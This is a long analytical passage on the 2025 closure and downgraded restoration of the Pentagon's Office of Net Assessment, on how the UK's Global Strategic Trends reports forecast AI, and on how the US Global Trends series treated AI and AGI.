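Hagel wanted his reorganisation complete by 1 January 2015. Marshall, who was 93, left on 5 January. Andrew May was acting director until Ashton Carter, who had replaced Hagel in February, appointed Jim Baker in May.

Baker had trained in electrical engineering and operations research. He had also been a strategist for two chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, so he was used to serving leaders with urgent problems. According to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth orders disestablishing of Office of Net Assessment* (2025), the Washington Post reported at the time that his appointment reflected Carter's interest in nearer threats as well as the long-term studies the office was known for.

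Most secretaries of defense stay for only a few years, so they have reason to want studies of the next five years, which can help them while they are still in the job. Such studies also give them a reason to keep the office. But the Joint Staff, the policy staff and the Defense Intelligence Agency already study near-term threats with far more people. If the director's papers come to resemble theirs, the next official who wants to cut a dozen jobs can reasonably ask why the Pentagon needs a separate office.

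Carter evidently still supported longer-range work, since he allowed the 2016 study of a protracted war with China or Russia. But Baker had none of the loyal support that Marshall had built up over four decades, and Senator Grassley, a critic of the office, soon became the best-known voice on it in Congress. His amendments to cut its budget and examine its spending failed, so the office reached the end of 2024 intact.

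### No legal guarantee

Closing the Office of Net Assessment would have saved at most about one part in 40,000 of the Pentagon's spending. This low cost protected the office less than it might seem, because Cohen and Hagel both wanted fewer people at headquarters, and by that measure even a small office was worth cutting or moving. A small office also has few people who depend on it. When the Pentagon tries to close a shipyard, thousands of workers complain to their representatives, whereas closing this office would upset only its staff, contractors and admirers.

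Some of those admirers were former staff working in Washington's think tanks. They could explain the office to legislators and journalists who would never see its secret papers. The legislators then wrote letters and gave statements. These may have changed Hagel's mind, and the timing fits. But he may never have intended to close the office, since Roll Call's report attributes the idea only to "some inside the Pentagon". The letters did not oblige the secretary to do anything in either 1997 or 2013.

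Marshall was probably the office's best protection. Maddrell compares him to the Queen of England, who had seen ten prime ministers come and go. A new defense secretary would have needed some confidence to dismiss an adviser whom Schlesinger, Brown and Cheney had all valued. But the reputation was Marshall's own, and the post lost much of it when he retired.

An act of Congress would have given the office firmer protection. According to the Historical Office's list, Congress created the post of Chief Management Officer, the Pentagon's top business manager, by law in December 2016, and it took another law to abolish it in January 2021. For the director of net assessment, the list cites a Pentagon directive but no law, and records that Hegseth abolished the post in March 2025 "by administrative action".

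## The 2025 closure and partial restoration of the Office of Net Assessment

On 13 March 2025 Pete Hegseth closed the Office of Net Assessment with a memo that also asked for a plan to rebuild it. Cohen had planned to move the office in 1997, and Hagel had put it under the policy staff in 2013, but neither had tried to disperse its staff or cancel its research, as Hegseth did. By late October Hegseth had restored the office, with less money and apparently a lower rank.

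### The memo

Hegseth gave four main instructions, according to Breaking Defense. The Pentagon's director of administration and management had to move every civilian employee into other "mission critical positions" in the department. Military staff had to return to their services for new posts. The top acquisition official had to make sure that contracting authorities terminated "all ONA contracts awarded for ONA and ONA-related requirements". The deputy secretary had 30 days to produce a plan for rebuilding the office to suit Hegseth's priorities.

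The instructions did not force anyone to leave the government, but they broke up a team of about a dozen people who had learned an unusual kind of work largely from one another. The instruction on contracts stopped most of the office's research, since outsiders did so much of it. Its wording was broad enough to cover security and administrative services as well as studies. Breaking Defense expected some Washington think tanks and research organisations to lose work.

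The plan was due by 12 April. In the parts of the memo that became public, Hegseth did not set a date for reopening the office or ask anyone to keep the old staff available in the meantime.

### "Disestablish" and "rebuild"

The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, announced that Hegseth had ordered the office's "disestablishment" and wanted a plan to "rebuild" it in line with the department's priorities, according to The Federalist's *Hegseth Guts Pentagon Office That Gifted Lucrative Contracts To Famed Russia Collusion* (2025). Disestablishing an office ends its formal existence, so that it no longer has staff, contracts or a director, while rebuilding it means creating an office again, possibly with other people and tasks.

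Headlines emphasised different parts of the announcement. Bertuca (2025), in *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment*, stressed the rebuilding. The conservative Washington Free Beacon's *Trump Shuts Down Pentagon Office Linked to Russiagate Probe* stressed the closure. It quoted Senator Grassley as "thrilled" that Trump was "abolishing this wasteful and ineffective office", although the Pentagon had not quite announced that.

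The order also made the closure easier to carry out than the rebuilding. Officials could close the office at once, because Hegseth had told them whom to move and what to cancel. For the rebuilding, they had only to write a plan, which he could reject or ignore. Two weeks earlier, Hegseth had frozen civilian hiring across the department, so that nobody could fill a vacant civilian post without his approval, according to Noury (2026), in *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*. A rebuilt office would therefore need his approval to hire civilians while the freeze lasted.

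### The official reasons

Parnell said the decision would focus resources on "the most pressing national security challenges", and promised that the department would continue to make rigorous, forward-looking assessments. These aims conflict, because the Pentagon set up the Office of Net Assessment to study problems that were not yet pressing, and a secretary who funds only work on the most pressing ones has no reason to pay for such an office. A spokesman later suggested that the office might reopen with a new focus on national security challenges, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported, but did not make clear how far ahead its staff would look.

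Accountability was a better reason for closing the office. In 2022 the inspector general's auditors found that unauthorised staff had approved invoices and that the office kept incomplete contract files. But they also found that its newer files were better than its older ones. They traced part of the trouble to Washington Headquarters Services, which appointed contract supervisors months late, and closing the office did not fix those delays.

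In 2020 Grassley had proposed a smaller budget for the office and a compulsory annual assessment. His position had hardened by 7 February 2025, when he wrote to Hegseth questioning whether the Pentagon still needed the office. He asked for information on the net assessments it had produced since 2007 and on its contracts over the previous decade. The answers could have settled whether the office was still doing its main job. Hegseth closed it 34 days after the letter, and if he had the answers by then, he did not include them in his public case for the closure.

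Grassley had spent five years asking for records and proposing amendments with little success, which is an argument for closing the office instead of reforming it. A new secretary who thought the office was no longer serving its purpose might also reasonably want to choose its staff and research from scratch, which is difficult while the old contracts are running. But Hegseth could have achieved much of this by replacing the director, suspending new contracts and reviewing the existing ones. The official statements do not explain why he needed to disperse the staff before anyone had planned the new office.

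### The Russia investigation

On 14 March the Defense Department's "Rapid Response" account on X gave a different kind of reason, accusing the office of taking part in the "Russian collusion hoax", according to RSIS (2025). The accusation referred to the contracts with Stefan Halper, the academic and FBI informant. Yang Zi, the RSIS commentator, took the post as support for his suspicion that politics was at least part of the motive.

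The post proves less than that. Its writer was defending a decision Hegseth had already made, and people often add arguments once a decision is criticized. The post does show that the department was content for the public to see the closure as a response to the Russia investigation. The accusation itself is weak, because the inspector general examined the contracts and did not report finding partisan use.

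Hegseth was also making many other cuts. The Pentagon eliminated roughly 78,000 civilian positions in 2025, about a tenth of its civilian workforce, Noury reports. In May Hegseth ordered staff cuts at the office that oversees weapons tests, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025). Gabbard scrapped the team that wrote *Global Trends* the same year. The Office of Net Assessment might well have lost staff or money even if it had never hired Halper. But a general drive for savings doesn't explain why Hegseth singled out an office of a dozen people in his second month. The political grievance and Grassley's long campaign explain that better, though there is no public evidence of how much either influenced him.

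### The objections

Krepinevich made the fullest case against the closure. CNAS (2025) posted his article, *Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust*, on 2 April, ten days before the rebuilding plan was due, so he still had some chance of influencing the plan. He argued that the office's independence had let it tell senior leaders things the rest of the department would not, and that they would need such advice even more in a period of rivalry between major powers. He thought the office's research budget was trivial by Pentagon standards.

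Thomas Mahnken, a former top Pentagon strategist, made a similar point about timing when he questioned the decision to dismantle an office that prepared the armed forces for long-term competition with major powers. Joe.My.God.'s *Hegseth Shutters Pentagon Office On Future Wars* quotes the New York Times report of his remarks.

Neither argument shows what the office was contributing in 2025. Krepinevich's best-known examples come from Marshall's time, and he says officials failed to heed the strongest recent one, the 2016 study of a long war. Even if he is right about the 1970s and 1980s, the office may not have been as good under Baker. Baker's supporters could not easily show that it was, because his assessments were secret.

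A stronger argument for the critics was that the work still needed doing, even if the office did it badly. Parnell accepted this when he promised further strategic assessments. Hegseth did not say publicly who would compare American and Chinese forces over twenty years while the office was closed. The intelligence agencies and the Joint Staff each do part of that work, but the agencies cover only the foreign side, and Joint Staff officers have careers in the services whose weapons they would assess.

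### What the closure saved

Grassley claimed that closing the office would save taxpayers more than $20 million a year, according to The Independent. That figure is at or above the top of the usual estimates of the office's cost. The savings were also smaller than the office's full cost, because the department continued to pay the civilians it reassigned and the officers it sent back to their services. When the government cancels a contract for its own convenience, it normally pays for the work already done and some of the cost of stopping, and it may get an unfinished study in return.

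By a generous estimate, the closure saved about $12 million. This assumes that the office would have spent $20 million a year, and that the Pentagon spent nothing on it or its former staff in the 225 days between the memo and the press reports of its restoration. The Pentagon, with a total annual budget of $850 billion, spends $12 million in less than eight minutes. If the office's normal cost was $10 million a year, the bottom of the reported range, the saving was about $6 million. From October onwards, the only continuing saving is the difference between the old budget and the new one.

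The losses are harder to quantify. Reopening the office with new staff would not restore what the former staff knew. Researchers whose contracts were cancelled may have taken other work. The closure also came in the first year of a presidential term, when a new administration writes its security and defense strategies and an adviser who compares rivals' long-term positions is most useful.

No one has shown that closing the office led the Pentagon to make a worse decision. This does not show that the office was useless, because an office that looks twenty or thirty years ahead can miss seven months of work without any visible effect. The Pentagon itself is unlikely to determine whether the closure did harm. Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office found in May 2026 that it had no plan to review the effects of its civilian cuts in general, although the law requires the secretary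 to analyse the effects before making such cuts. Even if it did review them, the Office of Net Assessment's dozen staff would have little effect on the results of a review covering 78,000 positions.

### The restoration

On 24 October 2025 The Washington Post reported the office's return under the headline "Hegseth restores, downgrades Pentagon Office of Net Assessment". The restored office had a smaller budget. Defense One later described the 2025 closure as temporary.

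The office's return supports Parnell's claim that Hegseth meant to rebuild it, and weakens the view that the March order abolished it permanently. But the return took more than seven months, and the deputy secretary had been given one month to write the plan. Hegseth may have intended all along to reopen a smaller office, or he may have changed his mind after former officials and members of Congress objected. The published reasons for the closure are consistent with either explanation.

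Baker, who had run the Pentagon's long-range assessments for ten years, did not return as director. In May 2026 he joined Anthropic to study AI and competition with China. Trump had ordered the government to phase out its use of the company over six months, and the phase-out was still under way when Baker joined.

### Whether the director's post came back

The Pentagon's historians still describe the Office of Net Assessment as closed. In the June 2026 edition of its list of key officials, the Department of Defense Historical Office put the director of net assessment among former and disestablished positions and wrote that Hegseth had disestablished both the office and the post on 13 March 2025. The entry in the August edition (Department of Defense, 2026) has the same wording, and neither entry mentions a restoration.

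The compilers may be behind. They warn that the list is not comprehensive and ask readers to report errors. In June they still had the Strategic Capabilities Office in the chapter on principal staff assistants, five months after Hegseth had taken that separate status away from its director. But they had made other recent changes. They updated the current officials on 24 June, and just after the entry on net assessment they recorded that on 16 October 2025 Hegseth had removed another official, the assistant for privacy, civil liberties and transparency, from the ranks of principal staff assistants. That was eight days before the Post's report, though there is no evidence that the same memo dealt with net assessment.

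The list's treatment of other posts suggests instead that Hegseth restored the office without restoring the post of director, and that a less senior official now runs it. The list usually includes a note when an abolished post comes back. For example, it notes that the Pentagon abolished the job of assistant secretary for international security policy in 1998 and re-established it in July 2001, and that the intelligence oversight assistant lost his functions to another office in 2014 before the deputy secretary revived the position in January 2021. It has no such note for the director of net assessment.

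A lower reporting line alone would not explain the entry. Marshall reported to the under secretary for policy in 1997, and again after Hagel's reorganisation, yet the historians list him as director without a break from 1973 to 2015. The Post's word "downgrades" would also fit an office that had lost its post of director. The loss of the post is still an inference from what the historians left out, and Hegseth could have created a new post under another title.

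The difference may matter more for the office's access to information than for its access to the secretary. MeriTalk reported that the head of the Strategic Capabilities Office kept his access to the secretary after losing his separate status, and Hegseth could also invite the head of a downgraded assessment office to brief him. But the Pentagon's 2009 directive gave the director of net assessment the authority to obtain reports from the rest of the department. If there is no director, someone else needs that authority, or the armed services can refuse to hand over data on their own weaknesses.

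It remains unclear who leads the restored office, whom that person reports to, how many people work there, and how much they can spend in fiscal 2026 and 2027. It is also unclear whether Congress has done anything to protect the office from being closed by another memo.

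## The UK's Global Strategic Trends and what it says about AI

The UK Ministry of Defence, unlike the Office of Net Assessment, publishes its long-range analysis at the lowest classification it can, so outsiders can trace how the ministry's expectations of AI changed between 2007 and 2024.

The series grew out of the 1998 Strategic Defence Review, which called for a group within defense to study the future role of the armed forces. According to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD identifies future strategic trends* (2014), the programme began in 2001. The first edition followed in 2003. A civil servant announcing the fifth edition in the Cabinet Office's *Horizon Scanning* (2014) gave the date as 2010, but that can't be right, because the government's online record shows that the Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends (fourth edition)* (2010) came out on 12 January 2010. The seventh edition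 also misdates the third edition to 2010, when it came out in January 2007.

### How the staff make an edition

Staff at the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre scanned continuously for signs of change and wrote up some of the results between editions of *Global Strategic Trends*. Policy officials in the Ministry of Defence commissioned *South Asia out to 2040* (2012), one of a series of surveys that also covered the Arctic, Europe and the South Atlantic. The staff planned to use its findings in the next full edition.

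The seventh edition divides the world into nine regions and five shared spaces, such as the oceans and cyberspace, and a small group worked on each topic. The groups produced more than 60 research papers, spoke to people in 40 countries and drew on 47 academic institutions. By the ministry's count, they dealt with more than 10,000 people. They also tried large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and always checked the results themselves.

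Such wide consultation makes the staff less likely to overlook something important, but it may also pull a report towards what most experts already believe. That is a disadvantage on a subject like AI, where specialists disagree sharply and a minority could be right.

The staff next compared the regions subject by subject and asked specialists to test the logic and evidence behind the findings, especially on technology. The staff arrived at 22 trends under six drivers of change: competition for global power, demographic pressures, climate change, technology and connectivity, economic and energy transition, and inequality and the pressure it puts on governments.

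The staff used *cross-impact analysis*, in which analysts judge how strongly each trend influences each of the others. The 22 trends require 462 judgments, because the effect of migration on trade may differ from the effect of trade on migration. In an invented example with four trends, analysts score each influence from 0 to 3. Dependence on AI scores 3 for its effect on power competition, 2 for inequality and 1 for migration, for a total of 6. Migration scores 1, 1 and 0 for its effects on the other three, for a total of 2, so an official with little time should watch AI first.

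The UK Ministry of Defence published its result as a diagram in which thicker lines show stronger links between trends. It concluded that almost all the trends influence one another to some degree, which is probably true but doesn't help a planner much to decide what to watch.

The scenarios start from a grid that the staff first drew for the sixth edition. One axis runs from a world dominated by states to one in which companies, large cities and criminal groups hold much of the power. The other runs from cooperation to competition. The four corners represent different kinds of world order:

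| | Cooperation | Competition |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful states | Multilateralism: most states work through shared institutions | Multipolarity: major powers lead rival blocs |
| Power spread among many actors | Network of actors: companies and cities help to govern | Fragmentation: everybody competes and cooperation is rare |

The real world is unlikely to match any corner exactly, so the staff wrote five scenarios that mix them. In one, shared dangers push states into a new multilateral settlement. In another, the present system survives under American leadership. In a third, China leads a new order. A fourth ends in a regional war and a retreat from globalisation. In the fifth, networks of companies, cities and other groups take over work that failing states can no longer do.

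Each scenario comes with *watchpoints*, events that would suggest the world is heading towards it. For the Chinese-led order, they include a Russian victory in Ukraine, an American retreat from international institutions, and the renminbi becoming the leading global currency. Readers can therefore reassess the scenarios before 2055, though nobody has to. The ministry assigns the scenarios no probabilities in its summary.

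The ministry published the seventh edition on 27 September 2024, as a 456-page full version and a 48-page summary. The report is not government policy, so the staff could describe a Russian victory without implying that ministers expect one. After publication, the staff write papers on what the trends mean for defense. They have published one such paper on the Nordic countries and planned to keep others classified.

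### AI in five editions

Rear Admiral Chris Parry, who ran the centre in 2007, compared its work to setting the odds on several runners in a race instead of betting on one. The centre's *Strategic Trends* (Ministry of Defence, 2007) uses "will" for a probability above 95 per cent, "likely" for above 60, "may" or "possibly" for above 10, and "unlikely" for below 10.

The staff rated it likely that AI combined with robots would allow killing without a human decision. In a paragraph on cognitive science, they called the "replication of genuine intelligence" possible before 2035. On their scale, that meant a chance above 10 per cent and presumably no higher than 60, since they did not call it likely.

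The ministry gave AI much less prominence when it presented the fourth edition. The summary lists climate change, inequality, population growth, scarce resources and the shifting balance of power as the forces that would transform the world by 2040, and does not mention technology.

The fifth edition, published in June 2014, included automation and work as a theme. The Cabinet Office highlighted the edition's forecast about "unmanned systems", machines that can carry out complex tasks without direct human involvement. It also highlighted the forecast that better data and faster computers would probably let people predict many things accurately, from crime hot-spots to the effects of climate change.

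For the sixth edition of *Global Strategic Trends*, published in October 2018, the UK Ministry of Defence chose 16 areas with a high potential to change humanity profoundly. Two of them concerned automation and the management of technological change. City Security Magazine's *Global Strategic Trends for security* quotes several passages on AI, apparently from this edition. They cover AI's benefits, its effect on jobs and its use by criminals or hostile groups.

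By 2024, dependence on AI had become one of the 22 trends in Global Strategic Trends, and the staff expected AI and related technologies to affect "virtually every area of human endeavour and lifestyle".

| Edition | What AI was expected to do | By when | Confidence | Human-level AI or loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third (2007) | "Enable the application of lethal force without human intervention" | 2036 | Likely (above 60%) | "Genuine intelligence" possible before 2035; the entry on AI risks concerns attacks by criminals and terrorists |
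| Fourth (2010) | Not among the forces that "will transform the strategic context" | 2040 | None given for AI | Neither in the ministry's summary |
| Fifth (2014) | Unmanned systems "as ubiquitous as computers are today" | 2045 | Likely | Neither in the Cabinet Office summary |
| Sixth (2018) | "Likely to bring many benefits", but "could be used maliciously by rogue actors" | No date in the quoted passages | Likely for benefits, "could" for misuse | Neither in the passages City Security Magazine quotes |
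| Seventh (2024) | Societies "increasingly automated and artificial intelligence-dependent" | By 2055 | "Will" | Neither among the drivers, trends or summarised scenarios |

A subject missing from a summary may still appear in the full edition, so the middle three rows are better evidence of what officials and journalists thought worth repeating than of everything the staff believed about AI.

### How the statements have held up

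The 2007 edition of *Global Strategic Trends* was right about the most ordinary use of AI, predicting that governments and companies would probably use it to manage knowledge and support decisions. It also predicted that criminals and terrorists would probably exploit the resulting dependence on it. Simpler, partly automated equipment was expected to change military training, so that soldiers would spend less time learning to operate a system and more time learning to judge when to use it.

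Their statement on human-level AI is harder to assess because they didn't define "genuine intelligence". By placing it next to the mapping of human brain functions, they implied that engineers would achieve it by copying the brain. The systems that later made the question urgent came mostly from training large neural networks on text and other data, which didn't require a map of the brain. The staff raised the right possibility but probably had the wrong mechanism in mind. The forecast still has about eight years to run, and without a definition, people will be able to argue about whether it came true.

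Even so, it was bold for a defense ministry to print this in 2007. Elsewhere in the chapter, the staff called it "difficult and foolish" to forecast technological breakthroughs in any depth. They also said the world might reach a technology ceiling lasting some time.

The probability scale makes mistakes easier to see. The staff rated it "unlikely", meaning a chance below 10 per cent, that Russia would threaten its western neighbours with direct military force. Russia seized Crimea seven years later and launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. One miss doesn't show the estimate was wrong, but the staff listed more than 500 outcomes, so a reader could eventually check whether more than six in ten of the "likely" ones had come true. A reader couldn't check a sentence such as "AI is likely to bring many benefits" in this way.

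Most later statements about AI were too vague for events to overtake. The closest to an exception is the fifth edition's suggestion, as the Cabinet Office summarised it, that by 2045 robots could work in many more areas, including surgery and customer service. In 2014 surgeons were already operating with robotic arms, though they controlled the arms themselves. By the time the sixth edition came out, many companies were answering customers with chatbots, which may or may not count as robots. Readers could not tell from the 2045 date how soon some of the change would come.

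Progress in AI also made the emphasis of some editions outdated. In 2012, midway between the fourth and fifth editions, a neural network won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and much of the field changed direction. The ministry's summary of the fourth edition gave defense planners no reason to watch for this. Between the sixth and seventh editions, language models went from research projects to products used by millions, and the ministry's own foresight staff tried them.

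Slow publication makes such gaps worse. The UK Ministry of Defence stopped considering new developments for the fifth edition on 30 April 2014, two months before publication. When the sixth replaced it in October 2018, the evidence in the fifth was more than four years old. The staff had a sensible answer in 2007, when they called their report a "live document" and promised to update it regularly on the web.

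The seventh edition of Global Strategic Trends says that societies will become "increasingly" dependent on AI. Events are very unlikely to prove this wrong, because it would be true if offices slowly adopted better software over thirty years, and also if AI systems could do most of the work that people now do in offices within five. A planner would need very different armed forces in those two cases, but can't tell from the trend which one is coming.

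### One trend among many

The 2007 edition of Global Strategic Trends named climate change, globalisation and global inequality, but not AI, as the three issues that would affect all human activity. Its science chapter gave two pages to its featured topic, a new race in space, and part of one sentence to genuine machine intelligence. If the staff really thought such intelligence had at least a one-in-ten chance of arriving within 28 years, they should have asked how it would affect the economy and the balance of power, as well as weapons.

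The fifth edition of the UK Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* treated technology in general, along with economics, religion and globalisation, as a trend so important that it ran through every subject. This is a sound way to handle AI in principle. The risk is that each chapter covers only a small part of AI's effect and none shows how large the combined effect might be.

The seventh edition of Global Strategic Trends includes AI in one of its six drivers, but it says the drivers interact, and in its account AI changes several of the other trends. It predicts that the pursuit of technological advantage will be central to competition between powers, and says East Asian countries might use automation to make up for shrinking workforces.

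None of the five scenarios in the published summary depends on AI, although the scenarios are where AI should matter most. One is titled "Existential threats drive a new multilateral accommodation". The threats that bring governments together in it are climate change, organised crime, a new pandemic, weapons of mass effect and the disruption of satellites. Some researchers and heads of AI companies had publicly called advanced AI an extinction risk in 2023, more than a year before publication. The staff could have written a scenario about this risk with little extra work and without endorsing the claim.

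Technology appears among the watchpoints mostly as something to regulate. The summary lists a global agreement on technology rules for one scenario, Chinese leadership in setting standards for another, and commercial control of regulation for a third. A planner would also want to know what happens if one side gets much better AI before anyone has agreed on rules.

A scenario in which one actor built AI far ahead of everybody else's would be hard to place in the grid of four worlds. If that actor were a company, power would have moved away from governments, which puts this world in the lower half of the grid, but both lower corners assume that many actors share power or compete for it. A government with the same lead would fit no better in the upper half, where states either cooperate through institutions or lead rival blocs. The axes measure what kind of actor holds power and how actors get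 along, but not how concentrated power is, which is one of the things AI might change most.

The ministry has reasonable grounds not to build its whole report around AI. In 2007 its staff valued being free of "fashionable trend or received wisdom". An edition that year organised around human-level AI might have distracted planners from Russia, climate change and the financial system, all of which caused problems sooner. Others in Britain can also study AI in detail. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios*, for example, covers only AI, and only up to 2030.

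This division of labour works if somebody combines the two kinds of study. A reader of the AI scenarios learns little about the world of 2055, and a reader of *Global Strategic Trends* could reasonably conclude that AI is one more pressure on that world, roughly comparable to migration or organised crime. That conclusion might be correct, but the staff reached it through their choice of format as much as through argument, since a report with 22 numbered trends gives each one similar prominence.

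### Use in defense reviews

The Ministry of Defence has long claimed that these reports influence policy. It says past editions informed the National Security Strategy, several defense reviews and the National Risk Assessment, and that the fourth edition informed a defense green paper, a consultation document that usually comes before firm decisions. Andrew Murrison, then a defense minister, made a similar claim when the fifth edition appeared.

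However, "informed" could mean that officials changed a purchase because of the report, or only that somebody had a copy. The ministry has an interest in describing its reports as useful, and in these claims it does not name a decision that officials changed because of one.

Officials sometimes seem to see the work early. The staff working on the seventh edition contributed emerging findings to the government's 2023 update of its foreign and defense policy, more than a year before the finished report was published. Outsiders can't easily trace this kind of influence, because officials who use a draft finding may never cite it. Early access is also a practical way around the slow publishing cycle, and would be especially useful for AI.

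In 2014 the Cabinet Office helped the fifth edition reach a wider audience outside the ministry by arranging a session where directors from across government could question the staff. Departments then added their own views to the trends.

When the seventh edition came out, the UK Ministry of Defence said the report "will be an important body of evidence" for the Strategic Defence Review that the new government had just announced. This was a statement of intent and does not show that the reviewers used the report. The review came out in June 2025. When the ministry revised the report's web page that September, it left the sentence in the future tense, although by then it could have named any findings the reviewers had used.

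Even a citation in the 2025 review would be fairly weak evidence that the report shaped the reviewers' view of military AI. They could have reached the same view from the war in Ukraine, from industry or from the armed forces' own experiments. The evidence would be stronger if they had adopted something distinctive to the report, such as one of its five scenarios or its judgment about which trends affect the others most.

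### From Shrivenham to military headquarters

The Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre belonged to Strategic Command, the part of the British armed forces that handled work common to all the services. On 1 July 2024 Strategic Command launched an Integration Design Authority, and the centre became Defence Futures. The seventh edition of Global Strategic Trends came out twelve weeks later under the centre's old name, presumably because the staff had finished most of it before the change.

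Defence Reform, a wider reorganisation, then ended that arrangement. The successor is part of the Military Strategic Headquarters. The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Futures and Force Design (F&FD)* describes the successor's mission as designing the forces Britain needs now and in future. Defence Futures had aimed to "challenge the status quo" and "inspire debate", which is closer to the traditional purpose of a think tank.

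The foresight team moved across with nearly the same job. It still runs *Global Strategic Trends*, works with partners abroad and contributes to thinking across government. The ministry now also expects it to support force design. The research team also survived and has a new contract for outside academic help.

Other work has moved or changed. Joint doctrine has its own team and web page. The ministry's page for the new unit does not list the lawyers who reviewed new weapons under Defence Futures. The people who write concepts for future operations used to look 20 years ahead and now look 15. They share a team with a new branch that studies the current force and tries to solve problems within five years.

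The foresight team still looks decades ahead, but its closest colleagues now work on nearer-term problems and will probably ask it for help. This could benefit the team, because it would work beside the people who decide what armed forces Britain should build. It would then have a better chance of affecting a decision than a separate centre with a large general readership.

It could also lose some of its freedom. In 2007 the Ministry of Defence said that much of the programme's value came from its independence from the ministry's decisions, which protected it from "accusations of compromise, lobby-group pressure or partiality". A foresight team that helps design the future force may find it harder to publish a trend that makes the chosen design look mistaken. An AI forecast could easily do this, for example by implying that a crewed warship due to serve until the 2050s would be obsolete by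 2040. The effect of the move will depend on whether the team can still publish such a finding under the ministry's name and whether senior officers want to hear it.

The ministry still maintains the seventh edition's web page and added a link to further work on future operating environments in March 2026. The unit's own page lists no eighth edition. The last four gaps between editions ranged from three to six years. If that pattern holds, the next edition will appear between late 2027 and late 2030. Until then, the ministry's main public account of the long-term future will be the one its staff finished in 2024.

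## The US Global Trends reports and what they say about AI

The National Intelligence Council mostly writes secret papers on problems that officials already face. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), a paper may be a single page on some aspect of the war in Ukraine or a months-long study of an adversary's nuclear weapons. *Global Trends* was unusual because the council published it and used very little secret information. Gregory Treverton, who chaired the council in President Obama's second term, wrote in 2021 that hardly any secret information helps an analyst look more than a year or so ahead.

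### From a conference to a series

The first edition, the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2010* (1997), grew out of conferences that the council and a research institute held at the National Defense University in autumn 1996. Academics, journalists, business people and officials discussed the world of 2010 on condition that their remarks would not be attributed to them. Barry Lowenkron, a member of the council's staff, then drafted the report. The council gave it a limited release in February 1997, weeks after President Clinton's second term began, and reissued it for the general public that November because of continued interest.

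Informing new administrations seems to have become an official purpose of the series only later. John Gannon, the chairman of the National Intelligence Council, introduced its *Global Trends 2015* (2000) as a way to make policymakers think "beyond their inboxes". His letter does not mention a new administration, although the report is dated 13 December 2000, the day after the Supreme Court settled that year's presidential election. By 2021 the council described the series as a framework for policymakers early in each administration.

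The timing helps because new officials have not yet spent years defending policies that a long-range report might call into question. But analysts do most of the work under the outgoing president, so the new team receives a report it did not ask for and may distrust.

The council consulted more widely as the series went on. For the 2000 edition, it held two workshops and helped sponsor 13 larger conferences, on subjects from migration to the defense industry. At one, soldiers and scientists discussed warfare in the far future. That October, it showed a draft to outside experts such as Joseph Nye of Harvard and Richard Haass of the Brookings Institution, and incorporated their comments. For the 2021 edition, according to its *Foreword*, the council also spoke to high school students in Washington, civil society groups in Africa and environmental groups in South America.

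These conversations were meant to expose the authors' blind spots. They also gave the authors so many subjects to fit into one report that an unusual opinion about a single technology could easily get lost.

Gale (2021) reports in *The NIC’s Global Trends 2040 Report* that the 2021 edition went first to Avril Haines, the new director of national intelligence, and then to President Biden and Congress. The council also wanted the public to read it, but Gale found the release muted. In 2015, by contrast, the council was about to present its work at South by Southwest, a large festival in Austin.

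### AI in seven editions

The 1997 edition did not mention AI. It covered cheap communications, genetically engineered crops and precision weapons. The council considered sharp breaks with the past rare and concentrated on gradual change rather than trying to forecast surprises, which made a subject like AI easy to leave out. In May 1997, between the limited release and the public one, IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. The omission was still reasonable at the time, because a chess machine had no obvious importance for national security.

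In 2000 the council gave science and technology much more weight. The overview and science chapter of its report cover information technology, biotechnology, new materials and nanotechnology, but again not AI. At least four of the conferences had dealt with technology, so the council had heard from plenty of scientists and engineers. It admitted that 15 years earlier few people had predicted the effects of the information revolution, and warned that progress would not be linear.

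AI entered the series mainly through robots. The 2004 edition, which looked ahead to 2020, still emphasised the convergence of information technology, biotechnology and nanotechnology. The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2025*, published in 2008, included service robots among the technologies that might be disruptive. The 2012 edition, which looked ahead to 2030, dealt more directly with jobs and suggested that full automation might become cheaper than sending factory work abroad.

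The January 2017 edition, which looked ahead to 2035, was the first to give AI a prominent place under its own name. In its list of main trends, the council warned that automation and AI could change industries faster than economies could adjust. Workers might lose their jobs, and poor countries might lose the usual route to development through cheap factory labour. The warning was substantive but not especially early. Economists had been arguing about automation and jobs for several years, and in March 2016 a program from the AI company DeepMind had beaten one of the world's best players of the board game Go.

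The National Intelligence Council gave AI its fullest treatment in the 2021 edition, dated March and released in April. In the chapter *Technology*, the council expected AI to benefit almost every aspect of life by 2040, including health care, transport, education, everyday software and crop yields. After consulting technology leaders, it chose AI as one of the technologies to examine closely, along with biotechnology and advanced materials and manufacturing.

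The Global Trends reports predicted that AI would transform almost all industries, creating some kinds of job and eliminating others, and that many people would work in teams with machines. They did not estimate how many jobs would be lost or when. They proposed education and retraining as the remedy. This assumes that there will still be enough kinds of work that people do better than machines.

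The reports were more definite about surveillance. Cameras and other sensors, combined with AI, would track people and vehicles, and authoritarian governments were likely to use the data to monitor and even control their populations. Privacy and anonymity "may effectively disappear". Companies and other organisations would be able to use faked video to promote a particular story.

The chapter predicted that AI would "confer strong advantages" in war on countries that built it into their armed forces. AI would improve existing weapons, defenses and cyber systems, and rivals would develop ways to confuse it. The chapter also warned that AI could lead to unintended fighting or escalation. Most of this is about improving equipment that armed forces already had. The chapter said little about how AI might change the balance between two particular countries, which is the first thing a net assessor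 would ask.

### How the council treated AGI

The 2021 edition defines AGI as a future system that may match or exceed a human being's understanding and capacity to learn. A chart of machine intelligence from 1970 to 2060 shows aircraft autopilots, spam filters, facial recognition and autonomous vehicles as narrow AI, which performs one specific task. The chart also includes AGI, with the caption "AGI emergence and capability are unclear".

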